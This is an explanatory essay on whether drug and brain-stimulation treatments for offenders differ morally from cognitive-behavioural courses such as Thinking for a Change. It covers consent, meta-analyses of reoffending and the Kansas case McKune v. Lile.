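# Neurointerventions and cognitive-behavioural programmes for offenders: are they morally different?

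## The two kinds of rehabilitation and the parity argument

In criminal justice, rehabilitation means changing offenders so that they are less likely to reoffend. Prisons and probation services mainly use psychological methods, often cognitive-behavioural programmes, which are structured courses that train offenders to notice and change the thinking and habits that lead to their offences. Some offenders also take medication for the same purpose, and researchers are studying whether other drugs, or electrical and magnetic stimulation of the brain, could reduce violence and impulsiveness. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether these physical treatments differ from the courses morally or only in technique.

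A man who has served time for assault, for example, may tend to hit people when he believes they are mocking him. On a cognitive-behavioural programme, he learns to notice that belief as it forms and to look for another explanation of a stranger's laugh, and he practises walking away. Another man, in prison for sexual offences, may be unable to stop thinking about sex. As part of his rehabilitation, he starts a drug that lowers his testosterone, and the thoughts gradually become weaker and less frequent. This happens without anyone persuading him of anything, except perhaps to take the drug.

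The testosterone-lowering drug is a neurointervention, which is a physical means of acting on the brain, such as a drug or an electric current, to change thought, feeling or conduct. A neurocorrective is a neurointervention given to an offender as part of the response to a crime, to prevent reoffending or aid rehabilitation. The term "neurocorrective" comes from the ethicists Pugh and Douglas, in *Neurointerventions as Criminal Rehabilitation*, and excludes ordinary medical treatment, such as antidepressants that a prisoner takes for depression. Reoffending here means committing a further offence after sentence or treatment, which researchers usually measure by arrests or reconvictions.

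### What is in use and what is under study

Dore‐Horgan (2022), in *‘If we don't have consent, we need to have beneficence’*, says that only two neurocorrectives, opioid substitution and libido-lowering medication, have got beyond the research phase. Opioid substitution replaces heroin or a similar drug with a prescribed one, such as methadone, which holds off withdrawal and so removes one reason to steal. Courts in the United Kingdom can include a Drug Rehabilitation Requirement in a sentence, and Dore‐Horgan says this requirement obliges offenders to submit to opioid substitution.

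Libido-lowering medication, popularly called chemical castration although it involves no surgery, comes in two main types. BBC News' *Chemical castration for sex offenders to be trialled in 20 prisons* explains that selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a common class of antidepressant, limit intrusive sexual thoughts, while anti-androgens reduce testosterone production and with it the sex drive. Countries from South Korea to the United States have adopted some form of chemical castration, according to CNA's *What is chemical castration and can it reduce sex crimes?* (2026). In England and Wales, a treatment service operates in a limited number of prisons (Winder, Grubin and colleagues, 2026). The government planned to extend a voluntary pilot from ten prisons to 20 in November 2026, with a wide rollout possible by late 2028, as GBC's *'Constructive discussions' with UK over measures being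 explored to tackle sexual offences* (2026) reported from the *Guardian*.

The English service also shows that the line between medicine and correction can be blurred. The BMJ article *Medication in men who have committed sex offences* points out that the health service funds it but it operates within the criminal justice system. Whether a prisoner's tablets count as a neurocorrective depends on why he is taking them.

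Other neurointerventions are still only prospects. Some widely used antidepressants have shown promise in reducing aggression, and divalproex, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, reduced impulsiveness in adolescents with explosive tempers. Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, cites both as signs of what may come, but the divalproex finding falls well short of showing that a drug can keep convicted adults from reoffending. Pugh and Douglas also include deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes surgically implanted in the brain; transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends magnetic pulses through the skull; and neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a live reading of it.

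In practice, the choice is often whether to add a drug to a psychological programme. BBC News reports that in England, libido-lowering drugs are used alongside psychiatric work on other causes of sexual offending, such as a desire for power and control, which lowering testosterone may not affect. Douglas mentions another reason to combine them, which is that the drugs may make psychological programmes more effective. The moral question remains, since someone could accept the programme and still object to adding the drug.

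### Offers, sentences and consent

The law can provide for an offender's treatment in two ways. The usual arrangement so far has been what Pugh and Douglas call the neurocorrective offer, in which the offender can accept treatment and serve less time, or refuse it and serve the normal term. The alternative is to make treatment a compulsory part of the sentence. Florida's law, for instance, mandates testosterone-lowering treatment for certain sexual offenders if a court-appointed medical expert finds them suitable.

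Governments can move from offering treatment towards compelling it. The South China Morning Post reported that in 2025 Shabana Mahmood, then the British justice secretary, announced an expansion of libido-lowering medication and told parliament she was exploring whether the government could make it mandatory.

Offenders enter cognitive-behavioural programmes by the same routes. Dore‐Horgan notes that courts can order perpetrators of domestic violence to attend cognitive-behavioural therapy or counselling programmes, and can require sexual offenders to undergo psychological therapy as part of a sentence or as a condition of parole. The law does not allow anyone to physically force an offender to attend or take part, but it does allow penalties for staying away, so he may attend without having freely agreed to.

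Many writers hold neurocorrectives to a stricter standard, which Douglas named the consent requirement. Under it, a neurocorrective is permissible only with the offender's valid consent. The requirement comes from medical ethics, where a doctor may not normally treat a competent adult without consent. Consent is valid when the person is capable of deciding, understands what the treatment involves and decides without coercion. A state that follows the requirement may never impose a neurocorrective as part of a sentence. It may make the neurocorrective offer only if a prisoner's acceptance can count as valid consent.

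It is disputed whether offenders can validly consent to treatment under this kind of pressure. Some lawyers regard the offer of treatment in place of a long prison term as inherently coercive. Douglas observes that most replies assume treatment requires consent and argue that the pressure falls short of coercion or leaves the prisoner's autonomy intact. He questions that assumption, and suggests that a crime may make an offender morally liable to some medical treatment without consent. Dore‐Horgan classes a neurocorrective as nonconsensual both when a sentence mandates it and when a parole condition puts coercive pressure on the offender to accept it, but Pugh and Douglas leave open that consent given under the same parole condition might be valid.

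### Direct and indirect interventions

On most modern views of the mind, a course that teaches a man to walk away from fights also changes his brain. Drugs and courses therefore cannot be distinguished simply by saying that a drug acts on the brain and a course acts on the mind. Writers who want to keep the contrast look instead at how the change comes about.

In *Neuroethics* (2007), the philosopher Neil Levy distinguished traditional ways of changing minds, such as offering evidence and argument or talking with a therapist, from direct manipulation of the brain by drugs, surgery or magnetic stimulation. Levy thought that many people presume direct manipulation to be worse, and argued that this general presumption is unjustified.

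The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel draw a similar distinction and argue that it matters. In an image that Pugh and Douglas quote, they compare the mind to machinery. An indirect intervention feeds the machinery material it is suited to handling, while a direct one alters the machinery. What a course leader says has to pass through the listener's hearing, understanding and existing beliefs, and he can dismiss it at several points. An anti-androgen enters the bloodstream and takes effect whatever he thinks of it. Bublitz and Merkel argue that people have most control over influences they can perceive, especially consciously, and that a direct intervention takes that control away.

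In these terms, a direct intervention reaches the mind through the brain's physical state, while an indirect one works through perception and the person's own mental processing. The distinction does not require belief in a soul. *Why Means Matter*, a chapter on how the law should treat interventions into other people's minds, defends it while explicitly rejecting crude mind–brain dualism and any appeal to what is natural. Using a device to measure or affect the brain does not by itself make an intervention direct. Neurofeedback needs a brain scanner or electrodes, but it works by showing people something and letting them respond, which makes it look more like training than medication.

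An intervention can also be indirect without engaging reasoning, which means changing a person's attitudes by giving reasons that the person can weigh, accept or reject. Bublitz and Merkel say that the psychological processes involved in an indirect intervention need not be rational. An image flashed too briefly to be noticed, for example, enters through the eyes but gives no reasons. Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), treats subliminal images and some forms of conditioning as wrongful for much the same reason as nonconsensual neurointerventions: they change people's mental states by processes that are insensitive to the reasons bearing on the change. A cognitive-behavioural programme is indirect, but how much it engages reasoning depends on what happens in the sessions, since an exercise can offer the offender a reason or drill a habit.

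### The argument in steps

The parity argument holds that neurocorrectives are no worse in principle than cognitive-behavioural programmes, because they share the features that people object to. Levy's book supplied a general ancestor, an "ethical parity principle". People think with the help of notebooks, tools and surroundings as well as brains, Levy reasoned, so altering those props is on a par with altering the brain, other things being equal. For offenders, the closest statement is a challenge in Douglas's 2014 article. Offenders already become liable to prison, fines, community service and psychological rehabilitation programmes, so anyone who insists on consent for medical treatment alone owes an explanation of what sets it apart. Douglas goes on to compare medical treatment mainly with prison. With the course as the comparison, the argument runs as follows:

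1. Cognitive-behavioural programmes change the brain, as neurocorrectives do.
2. Offenders take cognitive-behavioural programmes under pressure, as they would take neurocorrectives.
3. It is acceptable to give offenders cognitive-behavioural programmes under that pressure.
4. No other difference between the two treatments matters enough to make one acceptable and the other unacceptable.
5. Therefore neurocorrectives are acceptable in principle.

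The first two premises each remove an easy objection. Someone who says that the state should not alter people's brains must explain why it may run courses that do so, and someone who says that prisoners cannot freely agree to a drug must explain why the same prisoners can be sent on a course. A determined critic could reverse the argument at premise 3. If pressure undermines consent to the drug, perhaps it undermines consent to the course too, and the state should stop pressing people into either. The parity argument permits this conclusion, though few people who work on rehabilitation would welcome it.

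The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is awkward to defend because it is a negative claim. A critic needs only one difference that matters enough, so a defender has to show that each proposed difference is absent from some real cases, also present in cognitive-behavioural courses, or too slight to settle the matter.

The meaning of "pressure" in premises 2 and 3 determines what the conclusion permits. If it means offering prisoners earlier release for taking a course, the argument supports offering drugs on the same terms. If it means a court ordering the course, the argument supports ordering drugs too, which conflicts with the consent requirement. A reader can therefore accept the argument for offers but reject it for compulsory treatment.

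The argument holds only "in principle", so a treatment could pass every step above and still be a bad idea because it harms people or does not work. Pugh and Douglas take seriously the worry that a state which begins with safe and effective neurocorrectives will drift towards unsafe or useless ones, since the two may differ only in dose and officials can increase it in small steps. They mention psychosurgery, operations on the brain to change behaviour, as the most notorious case of misplaced confidence in a technical cure for crime.

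Compulsory treatment could also be abused. Dore‐Horgan points out that many likely candidates for it belong to groups the public fears and despises, which makes it easy to overestimate the danger they pose. The law in some jurisdictions already makes it possible to give sexual offenders hormonal drugs without valid consent, even when the drugs would not benefit them. Dore‐Horgan proposes limiting nonconsensual neurocorrectives to those that can be expected to benefit the recipient. None of this contradicts the parity argument, because its conclusion is compatible with banning every neurocorrective now available.

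### Four differences that might matter

Critics of the parity argument have to find something that premise 4 leaves out, or show that the pressure in premise 2 is not the same. They have tried to do this in four main ways.

- Pressure. The offer of a drug might bear on a prisoner differently from the offer of a course, because more is at stake or because the state is exploiting his situation. *The Neurocorrective Offer and Manipulative Pressure* (2025) argues that some offers of neurocorrectives are wrong on their face even where the offender's consent survives, since they can harm offenders and fail to respect their autonomy and rationality.
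- Entry into the body. An injection breaks the skin and puts a substance into the blood, and a course does neither. The objection appeals to a right to bodily integrity: a right against interference with one's body without consent. Its reach is uncertain at the edges, since Pugh and Douglas call electrical stimulation through the skull only doubtfully or minimally invasive.
- Interference with the mind. The point of a neurocorrective is its effect on thought, feeling and desire, so the body may be the wrong place to look. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) define a right to mental integrity, by analogy with the bodily right, as a right against certain kinds of nonconsensual interference with the mind. Everything turns on which kinds, because conversation changes minds as well.
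- Engagement of reasoning. A course can give an offender reasons to live differently, and a drug cannot. The legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw, whose view Pugh and Douglas discuss, objects that changing offenders' values without including them in a moral dialogue treats them as objects. Shaw would allow some direct interventions, such as one that strengthens attention, if they help an offender to take part in that dialogue.

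## A prison thinking-skills course

*Thinking for a Change* is one of the best-known cognitive-behavioural programmes for offenders. It comes from the National Institute of Corrections, a US federal agency that supports prisons and probation services, which has trained more than 10,000 people to lead the course. Prisons, jails, probation offices and parole offices run it, but the number of offenders who take it is hard to estimate. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Criminal Offending* (Gorman and VerBruggen, 2024) cites a survey from 2015 and 2016 in which 5% of the state corrections departments that replied said they used it to prepare prisoners for release, but the survey did not count participants.

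The current, fifth edition has 25 lessons, usually taught in 30 two-hour sessions. At the recommended two sessions a week, the course takes about 15 weeks. Groups have eight to twelve members, who do homework between sessions, and newcomers can join only at set points. Specially trained corrections staff lead the sessions. They need not be psychologists, since providing cognitive-behavioural therapy does not require a licence.

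### The lessons in order

The course's three strands are cognitive restructuring, social skills and problem solving, according to the official *Thinking for a Change and Cognitive-Behavioral Programs Annotated Bibliography*. Cognitive restructuring means examining one's own thoughts and replacing the ones that lead to trouble.

The previous edition, which also had 25 lessons, began with the basic skills people need to talk in a group. Members practised listening, asking questions and giving feedback, and then learned to name their own feelings. The lessons on thinking came next, starting with the idea that thoughts steer actions. The following lessons taught a three-step method: notice what you are thinking, recognise the thoughts that could get you into trouble, and replace them with other thoughts. Each member then presented an example from his own life to the group.

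After that, the course returned to social skills and taught harder ones: understanding how someone else feels, making a complaint, apologising, responding to anger and negotiating. In each lesson, the leaders broke the skill into a few steps and acted it out. Each member then tried it in a role-play of a situation he expected to face, and the others told him how closely he had kept to the steps. For homework, he used the skill outside the group and wrote down what happened.

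The remaining lessons taught a routine for solving problems. The member stops and thinks, states the problem, sets a goal and gathers information, lists his choices and their likely consequences, makes a plan, carries it out, and judges how it went. How he states the problem matters a good deal. A prisoner whose cellmate owes him money leaves himself more options if he starts with "He owes me twenty dollars and I need it by Friday" than with "He's disrespecting me", which suggests a fight.

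The fifth edition adds an aftercare programme with no fixed end, in which people who have finished the course practise its skills on their current problems.

### A written report on a fight

In the lessons on thinking, members write a "thinking report" with four parts: a short factual account of a situation, their thoughts at the time, their feelings, and the attitudes or beliefs behind them.

Suppose that a man serving a sentence for assault has punched another prisoner in the dinner queue. His report might read:

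- Situation: I was in the dinner queue. Two men behind me laughed. I turned round and hit one of them.
- Thoughts: They're laughing at me. He thinks I'm soft. Everybody's watching. If I let this go, they'll all start.
- Feelings: embarrassed, angry, a bit scared.
- Beliefs: Nobody laughs at me and gets away with it. In here you have to hit first.

The first part is harder to write than it looks. His first draft might say that two men were mocking him, and the leader would ask him to move that to the second part, because he heard only laughter. Many people who do this exercise find that they have never separated what they observe from how they interpret it.

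The leader and the group then ask which of the thoughts led to the punch. "They're laughing at me" probably started the anger, but "if I let this go, they'll all start" made hitting someone seem necessary. Next they consider whether the thoughts were accurate. Gorman and VerBruggen list several kinds of distorted thinking that are common among offenders, including mind-reading, of which "he thinks I'm weak" is a standard example. The group asks whether the man heard his name, whether he had spoken to either of them that day, and what else people laugh about in a queue.

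Finally, he looks for thoughts that would have led to a different reaction. He might write "I don't know what they're laughing at" or "if I hit him, I lose my release date". In the general procedure that Gorman and VerBruggen describe, a person rates their distress at the start and again after reinterpreting the event. The man might rate his anger at nine out of ten as he remembers it, and at five when he imagines having had the new thoughts.

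The first replacement thought casts doubt on his belief that the men were mocking him, and the second gives him a reason not to hit them even if they were. His belief that "in here you have to hit first" is harder to deal with, because in a violent prison it may be partly true, and the group may only be able to show him what he loses by acting on it. The exercise also depends on his honesty, since a man who wants a good report for the parole board can write whatever he thinks the leader would like to read.

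### Four kinds of technique

The course uses four kinds of technique, and the incident in the queue could involve all of them.

| Technique | What happens | In the dinner-queue case |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | The leader or group questions a belief, or points out what follows from acting on it | Someone asks how he knew the laughter was about him |
| Practising a skill | The member repeats a routine until it comes easily | He writes a report each time he loses his temper, and rehearses pausing before he turns round |
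| Role-play | The member acts out a situation and hears how he did | Another member laughs behind him while he practises staying in line |
| Reward or sanction | Someone makes a response pay off or cost something | The leader praises him for staying in line |

Many exercises combine several of these. The thinking report gives the man reasons to doubt what he thought, and he writes repeated reports so that noticing his thoughts becomes a habit. Some cognitive-behavioural programmes teach "thought stopping", in which a person interrupts an unwanted thought as soon as it appears. This involves practice and hardly any argument, although the leader may first explain why it is worth doing.

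Rewards and sanctions come from the leader and from the prison. A leader may show approval when a member speaks against crime and disapproval when he defends it, and may have to report him for breaking the terms of his probation. Prisons also reward attendance. Gorman and VerBruggen mention cash, good-behaviour credits, shorter sentences and priority for a place in a halfway house. These incentives may get a man to attend without changing how he thinks about laughter behind him. The sorting does not settle whether role-play and reward engage his reasoning.

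### Brain changes after therapy

The first premise of the parity argument is that cognitive-behavioural programmes change the brain. Researchers have looked for such changes mainly in people with depression or anxiety. Zwiky, Borgers and colleagues (2025), in *Limbic gray matter increases in response to cognitive-behavioral therapy*, scanned 30 outpatients with major depression before and after 20 sessions of therapy. They found increases in grey matter, the tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies, in limbic regions, which are involved in emotion and memory. Because the study compared these patients with 30 healthy people and had no group of depressed people who went without therapy, it is hard to tell whether the therapy caused the increase or it would have come with recovery anyway.

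Sheline, Thase and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroimaging changes in major depression with brief computer-assisted cognitive behavioral therapy*, addressed part of this problem by randomly assigning 72 depressed patients to treatment or a waiting list. The treatment was short, with five therapist sessions plus computer exercises. The researchers reported changes after treatment in connectivity, which is how closely activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. In a study of 59 patients with depressive disorders, Borgers, Zwiky and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in brain function during negative emotion processing following cognitive–behavioural therapy*, reported changes in how patients' brains processed negative emotion after a course of therapy in ordinary care.

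Two reviews that pool such studies also report changes, but both make them look more certain than they are. *Activation Likelihood Estimation Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that therapy for anxiety and depression raised activity in a part of the frontal lobe above the eyes and in a region next to the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The analysis did not correct for the very large number of points in the brain that it tested, so some of its results may be due to chance. An earlier review, *Neural Effects of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Psychiatric Disorders*, left out studies that found no significant change, so its results can suggest where detectable changes occur but cannot show how often therapy produces them.

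None of these studies was about offenders. Researchers have scanned violent offenders, but usually for another purpose. *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence* brings together comparisons of violent and non-violent people. In one, researchers compared 19 violent offenders with 24 non-offenders and found no difference in grey matter in the three regions they measured. Such a comparison could show whether and how violent people's brains differ, but not how a course affects them.

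The closest work with offenders involves neurofeedback, which is training based on a live reading of brain activity. Van der Schoot, Wilpert and van Horn (2024), in *Neurofeedback and meditation technology in outpatient offender treatment*, gave it to eight outpatients alongside their usual treatment, which was mostly cognitive-behavioural. They examined whether the training was practical, but did not test whether the usual treatment changed anyone's brain. They also describe an earlier study of ten perpetrators of domestic violence. The group given neurofeedback ended up with less beta activity, a fast brain rhythm associated with alertness, than the group that was not. But the participants reported about as much anger, stress and aggression as before.

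The premise that the course changes the brain doesn't depend on scans of offenders, because all learning changes the brain. If the man in the dinner queue remembers on Tuesday what the group said on Monday, something in his brain has changed. The same is true when he learns chess, reads a letter from his daughter or hears a threat from his cellmate. If the course left no trace in his brain, it could not affect what he does the next time someone laughs behind him. A study that found no change after a course would therefore show only that the change was too small or too scattered for the scanner to detect.

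So the premise answers the general objection to altering offenders' brains, but it cannot show that two ways of altering the brain are morally alike. A reading lesson and a blow to the head both alter it, and nobody thinks they are equally acceptable. More detailed scans would not help much. Even if a drug and a course calmed exactly the same region, a critic who objects that the drug works whatever the offender thinks of it would have just as much reason to object, because the objection is to how the change came about and the scan shows only the result.

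### How much courses reduce reoffending

For years, the main evidence that these courses work was a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of many studies, that Nana Landenberger and Mark Lipsey published in 2005. They and Sandra Wilson published a fuller version in 2007, which Gorman and VerBruggen summarise. The 2007 version pooled 58 studies of offenders in general and found that 40% of a typical control group reoffended, compared with 30% of those who had the therapy, a reduction of about a quarter.

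Programmes that concentrated on cognitive restructuring and anger control had better results, as did those that took higher-risk offenders and had fewer dropouts. Programmes that used rewards and penalties to modify behaviour did worse, as did those that focused on the harm to victims. The programmes also differed in many other ways, so these comparisons do not prove that dropping the rewards would improve a course. Lipsey and colleagues calculated that an ideal programme might cut reoffending by about half. It would hold two sessions a week for 16 weeks, take moderately high-risk offenders, teach anger control and interpersonal problem solving, be delivered to a high standard and have no dropouts. Thinking for a Change comes close to that timetable, but no prison can expect every participant to finish a four-month course.

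The figure of a quarter may overstate the programmes' effect, because many of the 58 studies compared people who took a programme with similar people who did not, without assigning them at random. People who join a course may be more determined to change than those who stay away, in which case they would reoffend less even if the course did nothing. Only six studies were randomised, took place under ordinary conditions and kept enough of their participants.

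Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism*, therefore included only randomised trials. They found 29, with 9,443 participants in seven countries. The trials covered every kind of psychological treatment in prison, including cognitive-behavioural courses, music therapy and vocational training. Overall, the treatments reduced reoffending, with an odds ratio of 0.72.

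An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, and the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. To turn the ratio into a reoffending rate, one needs to know how many people reoffend without treatment. Beaudry and colleagues note that between a third and a half of released prisoners typically reoffend within two years, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. The calculation is then:

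1. Without treatment, the odds of reoffending are 40 ÷ 60 = 0.667.
2. With treatment, they are 0.667 × 0.72 = 0.48.
3. The rate with treatment is 0.48 ÷ (1 + 0.48) = 0.324, or about 32%.

Reoffending would fall from 40% to 32%, or by about eight prisoners in every 100. This is a relative cut of about 19%, though an odds ratio of 0.72 is easily misread as a cut of 28%.

The result changed when Beaudry and colleagues excluded trials that treated fewer than 50 people, a check they had planned in advance. They also looked separately at different kinds of treatment among the larger trials. The table gives their odds ratios and the same conversion for each. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far the true figure might be from the estimate.

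| Trials | Odds ratio | Reoffending if 40% reoffend without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 trials | 0.72 (0.56–0.92) | 32% (27–38%) |
| 14 larger trials | 0.87 (0.68–1.11) | 37% (31–43%) |
| Six larger trials of cognitive-behavioural programmes | 1.00 (0.69–1.44) | 40% (32–49%) |
| Two larger trials of therapeutic communities | 0.64 (0.46–0.91) | 30% (23–38%) |

Small trials can mislead because chance affects their results more. If a course is useless and 40% of men reoffend with or without it, then in about one in eight trials with 20 men per group, the reoffending rate will be at least 20 percentage points lower among those who took the course. With 500 men per group, this would almost never happen. Chance makes a useless course look harmful as often as it makes it look helpful, so the average across all small trials would be unbiased. The average becomes biased when researchers publish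 only the favourable trials. Large trials cost so much that researchers are likely to publish them whatever the result.

Researchers can check for this with a funnel plot, a graph of each trial's result against its precision, which depends largely on its size. The large trials should cluster near the average, with the small ones scattered evenly on both sides. If small trials with disappointing results are missing, the plot has a gap on one side. Beaudry and colleagues saw a lopsided plot, and Egger's test, a statistical test of the same pattern, confirmed it. They then used trim and fill, which estimates how many trials are missing and adds imaginary ones to make the plot symmetrical. This moved the odds ratio for all the trials from 0.72 to 0.86, almost the same as in the larger trials.

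Unpublished failures may be only part of the explanation. A small trial may have a few enthusiastic leaders who know every participant, so its course may really work better than the version a prison service later runs in 50 jails. The 2007 meta-analysis found better results for programmes run as research projects, which tend to have motivated staff. Under either explanation, the larger trials are the better guide for deciding whether to offer a course across a prison system.

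The odds ratio for cognitive-behavioural programmes was almost exactly 1, meaning no effect. But the six trials tested very different programmes. One was a parenting course, and another delivered its lessons by computer. The largest trial randomly assigned 4,072 men in Canada to cognitive skills training or a waiting list, but had reoffending data for only about half of them. The only trial to report a significant reduction in reoffending tested a ten-session course in two British prisons for men who become violent when they drink. None of the six tested Thinking for a Change.

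The confidence interval is also wide. If 40% of offenders reoffend without a course, the interval for those who take one runs from 32% to 49%, so these programmes might help a fair amount or do harm. Harm is a real possibility. England withdrew its main prison course for sexual offenders after researchers found slightly more sexual reoffending among men who had taken it. The interval narrowly excludes the earlier estimate of a fall from 40% to 30%. That fall corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.64, and the most favourable end of the interval is 0.69.

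It is not clear why the two meta-analyses disagree. Beaudry and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker studies in earlier reviews. They also suggest that a prison course may achieve little if nobody helps the person find housing and work after release. Both explanations are plausible, but Lipsey and colleagues found that randomised studies gave much the same result as the others, and that programmes in prison did about as well as those outside. The later result rests on only six larger trials of varied courses, so it could partly reflect which courses researchers happened to test. Gorman and VerBruggen conclude that cognitive-behavioural therapy can have a modest effect on offending. This seems about right, although even a modest effect is uncertain for courses delivered only in prison.

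Therapeutic communities, in which prisoners live together and daily life in the unit is part of the treatment, did better, but the evidence comes from only two trials. Both offered participants voluntary help after release. In one, 42% of those who accepted this help returned to custody, compared with 86% of those who did not. That gap is too large to attribute to the help alone, since the people who accepted it were probably more determined to stay out of prison. Beaudry and colleagues left this comparison out of their pooled estimate for that reason.

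The evidence for Thinking for a Change is encouraging but limited. The National Institute of Corrections, which publishes the course, describes it as routinely proven to reduce reoffending when staff deliver it properly. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, more cautiously rates it "Promising". CrimeSolutions cites less reoffending among participants than in a control group after six months, a short follow-up given that many people reoffend in their second year out of prison.

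Newer studies are mostly of other groups. *Choose to Change*, a Chicago programme that Gorman and VerBruggen describe, gives teenagers at high risk of violence therapy sessions and at least eight hours of mentoring a week for six months. In a randomised trial, nearly 40% of the control group had been arrested after three years, and the rate was about five percentage points lower among those offered a place. The effect on the total number of arrests was weaker and, by then, not statistically significant. The trial does not show how much of the effect came from the therapy rather than the mentoring, which took up much more of the teenagers' time. *Interventions to reduce harms related to drug use* (2024), a review in *The Lancet Public Health*, covers many kinds of help for people who use drugs and have been in prison, so it does not provide a newer estimate for thinking-skills courses.

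These figures matter for the third premise of the parity argument, that it is acceptable to give offenders cognitive-behavioural programmes under pressure. If the courses reliably cut reoffending by a quarter, someone could defend the pressure by pointing to the crimes it prevents. With an effect between modest and nil, that defence is much weaker, and supporters have to rely more on the claim that a course does little harm and treats the offender as someone who can think for himself. It would also be inconsistent to reject a drug for lack of large trials while ordering people onto courses whose large trials show no clear benefit.

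None of the treatments that Beaudry and colleagues reviewed was described as compulsory, so the trials leave a gap in the evidence where the pressure to attend is greatest. The participants had volunteered, though some may have felt that they had little choice or hoped to gain something by it. A man whom a judge sends on a course may get something very different out of the same 30 sessions than a man who asked for a place.

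## Treatment under pressure in Kansas and England

Researchers have rarely measured how much pressure prisoners feel to join a course, but court records and government documents show how prisons apply it. In Kansas, a man who refused treatment for sexual offending lost privileges and his place in a safer unit. In England, a man who missed such a course could lose his best chance of release. Both programmes used talk rather than drugs, which makes them a good test of the parity argument's second premise, that offenders take courses under pressure, just as they would take neurocorrectives.

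### What Kansas asked of Robert Lile

In 1982 Robert Lile lured a high school student into his car and raped her at gunpoint. He testified that she had consented, but a jury convicted him of rape, aggravated sodomy and aggravated kidnapping. In 1994, a few years before his expected release, Kansas prison officials ordered him to join their Sexual Abuse Treatment Program. He refused and sued, and the US Supreme Court decided the case, *McKune v. Lile*, in 2002. The justices wrote three opinions, published together on the legal information site FindLaw. They agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about how much weight to give them.

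The programme lasted 18 months and included substantial daily counselling. Men learned to recognise the thoughts and feelings that came before their offences and to avoid relapse. They first had to sign an "Admission of Responsibility" for the crime that had put them in prison. They also had to write down their whole sexual history, including any uncharged offences, and take a polygraph test to check that it was true and complete.

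According to the US Department of Justice's *McKune v. Lile* brief, staff generally kept this information to themselves but told prisoners in advance that confidentiality had limits. Kansas law required staff to report uncharged sexual offences against minors. The state refused to promise that prosecutors would never use what a man wrote, although they had not yet done so. Signing the form might also expose Lile to a perjury charge, because he had sworn at his trial that the sex was consensual.

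If he refused, the prison would move him from the highest privilege level to the lowest.

| | Before refusing | After refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Medium | Maximum |
| Cell | Shared with one man | Shared with three men |
| Pay | Up to the minimum wage | $0.60 a day |
| Prison shop, per pay period | Up to $140 | Up to $20 |
| Money sent to family, per pay period | More than $30 allowed | Up to $30 |

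He would also lose his personal television, some visits and some use of the gym. His sentence would not get longer, and his eligibility for parole would not change.

### How the justices judged the pressure

Lile relied on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which the state may not compel anyone to be a witness against himself. The justices therefore had to decide whether Kansas was compelling him to confess, and nobody asked them whether a prisoner in his position could validly consent to therapy. But they did have to decide how severely a state may penalise a prisoner for refusing, and that question arises equally whether he refuses to take medication or to confess.

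Kansas won by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy, writing for four of the five, held that a prison may attach consequences to refusing a genuine rehabilitation programme if they are related to the programme's aims and are not "atypical and significant hardships" by the standards of prison life. He thought Lile's losses easily met this test. The prison had an ordinary reason for the transfer, since it needed his bed for someone willing to take the course. The Court had also accepted much harder choices, such as making a man on death row decide whether to speak at his clemency interview, knowing that officials may hold his silence against him.

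Kennedy also rejected the idea that taking something away is worse than declining to give it. He imagined two prisoners with the same crime and sentence, one of whom happens to be in medium security and the other in maximum. If the prison tells both that only men who take the course may live in medium security, they have the same choice, yet on Lile's theory the first man is under threat and the second has received an offer.

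Justice O'Connor supplied the fifth vote, though she thought Kennedy's test allowed too much pressure. She agreed with the dissenters that Kansas was imposing burdens on Lile rather than withholding benefits, but she found the burdens minor. The prison would still house and feed him, and he could still see his family, his lawyer and members of the clergy. In earlier cases the Court had found compulsion where people stood to lose their livelihoods, and she did not think a smaller shop allowance was comparable. She also thought Lile had not proved how dangerous maximum security would be.

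Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, pointed out that Kansas imposed the same loss of privileges for theft, arson and assault. Lile had earned medium security through six years of good behaviour and kept it for another five, and he could not earn it back while he refused the course. Kansas had also ordered him to take part, when it could have asked for volunteers, as the federal prison service did. Stevens cited research in which men who felt more pressure to enter treatment dropped out more often. He also raised the possibility that the jury had wrongly convicted Lile, in which case Lile could have joined the programme only by signing a false confession.

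Kennedy's example of two prisoners is a problem for anyone who relies heavily on the difference between a penalty and a withheld reward. But the example works because chance has put one man in the better unit, whereas Lile had earned his place there. Stevens is more convincing on this point, and counting O'Connor, five of the nine justices saw the transfer as a burden.

If Kansas had asked Lile to take a testosterone-lowering drug instead, with the same consequences for refusing, the pressure would have been the same. If $0.60 a day and a crowded cell are too little to compel a confession, they are presumably too little to compel a man to take a tablet. If Stevens is right that they punish refusal, they would also punish a man for refusing the drug. In one respect Lile would even give up less by taking the drug, since he wouldn't have to confess to anything. Someone who would let Kansas pressure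 him into the course but not into the drug must therefore object to something about the drug itself.

### Courses and release in England

Kansas did not change Lile's release date, whereas the usual offer of a neurocorrective concerns when the offender will be released. England is a closer comparison, because prisoners there could be released as a reward for completing a course of therapy.

Unlike most prisoners, a prisoner on an indeterminate sentence doesn't know when he will get out, only the minimum he must serve, called the tariff. After that, he stays in prison until the Parole Board is satisfied that the public no longer needs protection from him, which may take years or never happen. English courts could pass one such sentence, imprisonment for public protection, from 2005 until Parliament abolished it in 2012. A prisoner in this position has to show that he has become less dangerous,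 and one of the few ways to do this in prison is to complete a course aimed at his offending.

The main programme for men convicted of sexual offences was the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme, a cognitive-behavioural course that prisons used from 1992. Men met in groups of eight for a total of about 180 hours. *Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme* (Mews, Di Bella and Purver, 2017) reports that, for much of the programme's history, men had to give an account of the offence that matched the victim's statement, and did exercises meant to increase their empathy for victims. Leaders also challenged the beliefs behind the offence, much as they would on a thinking-skills course.

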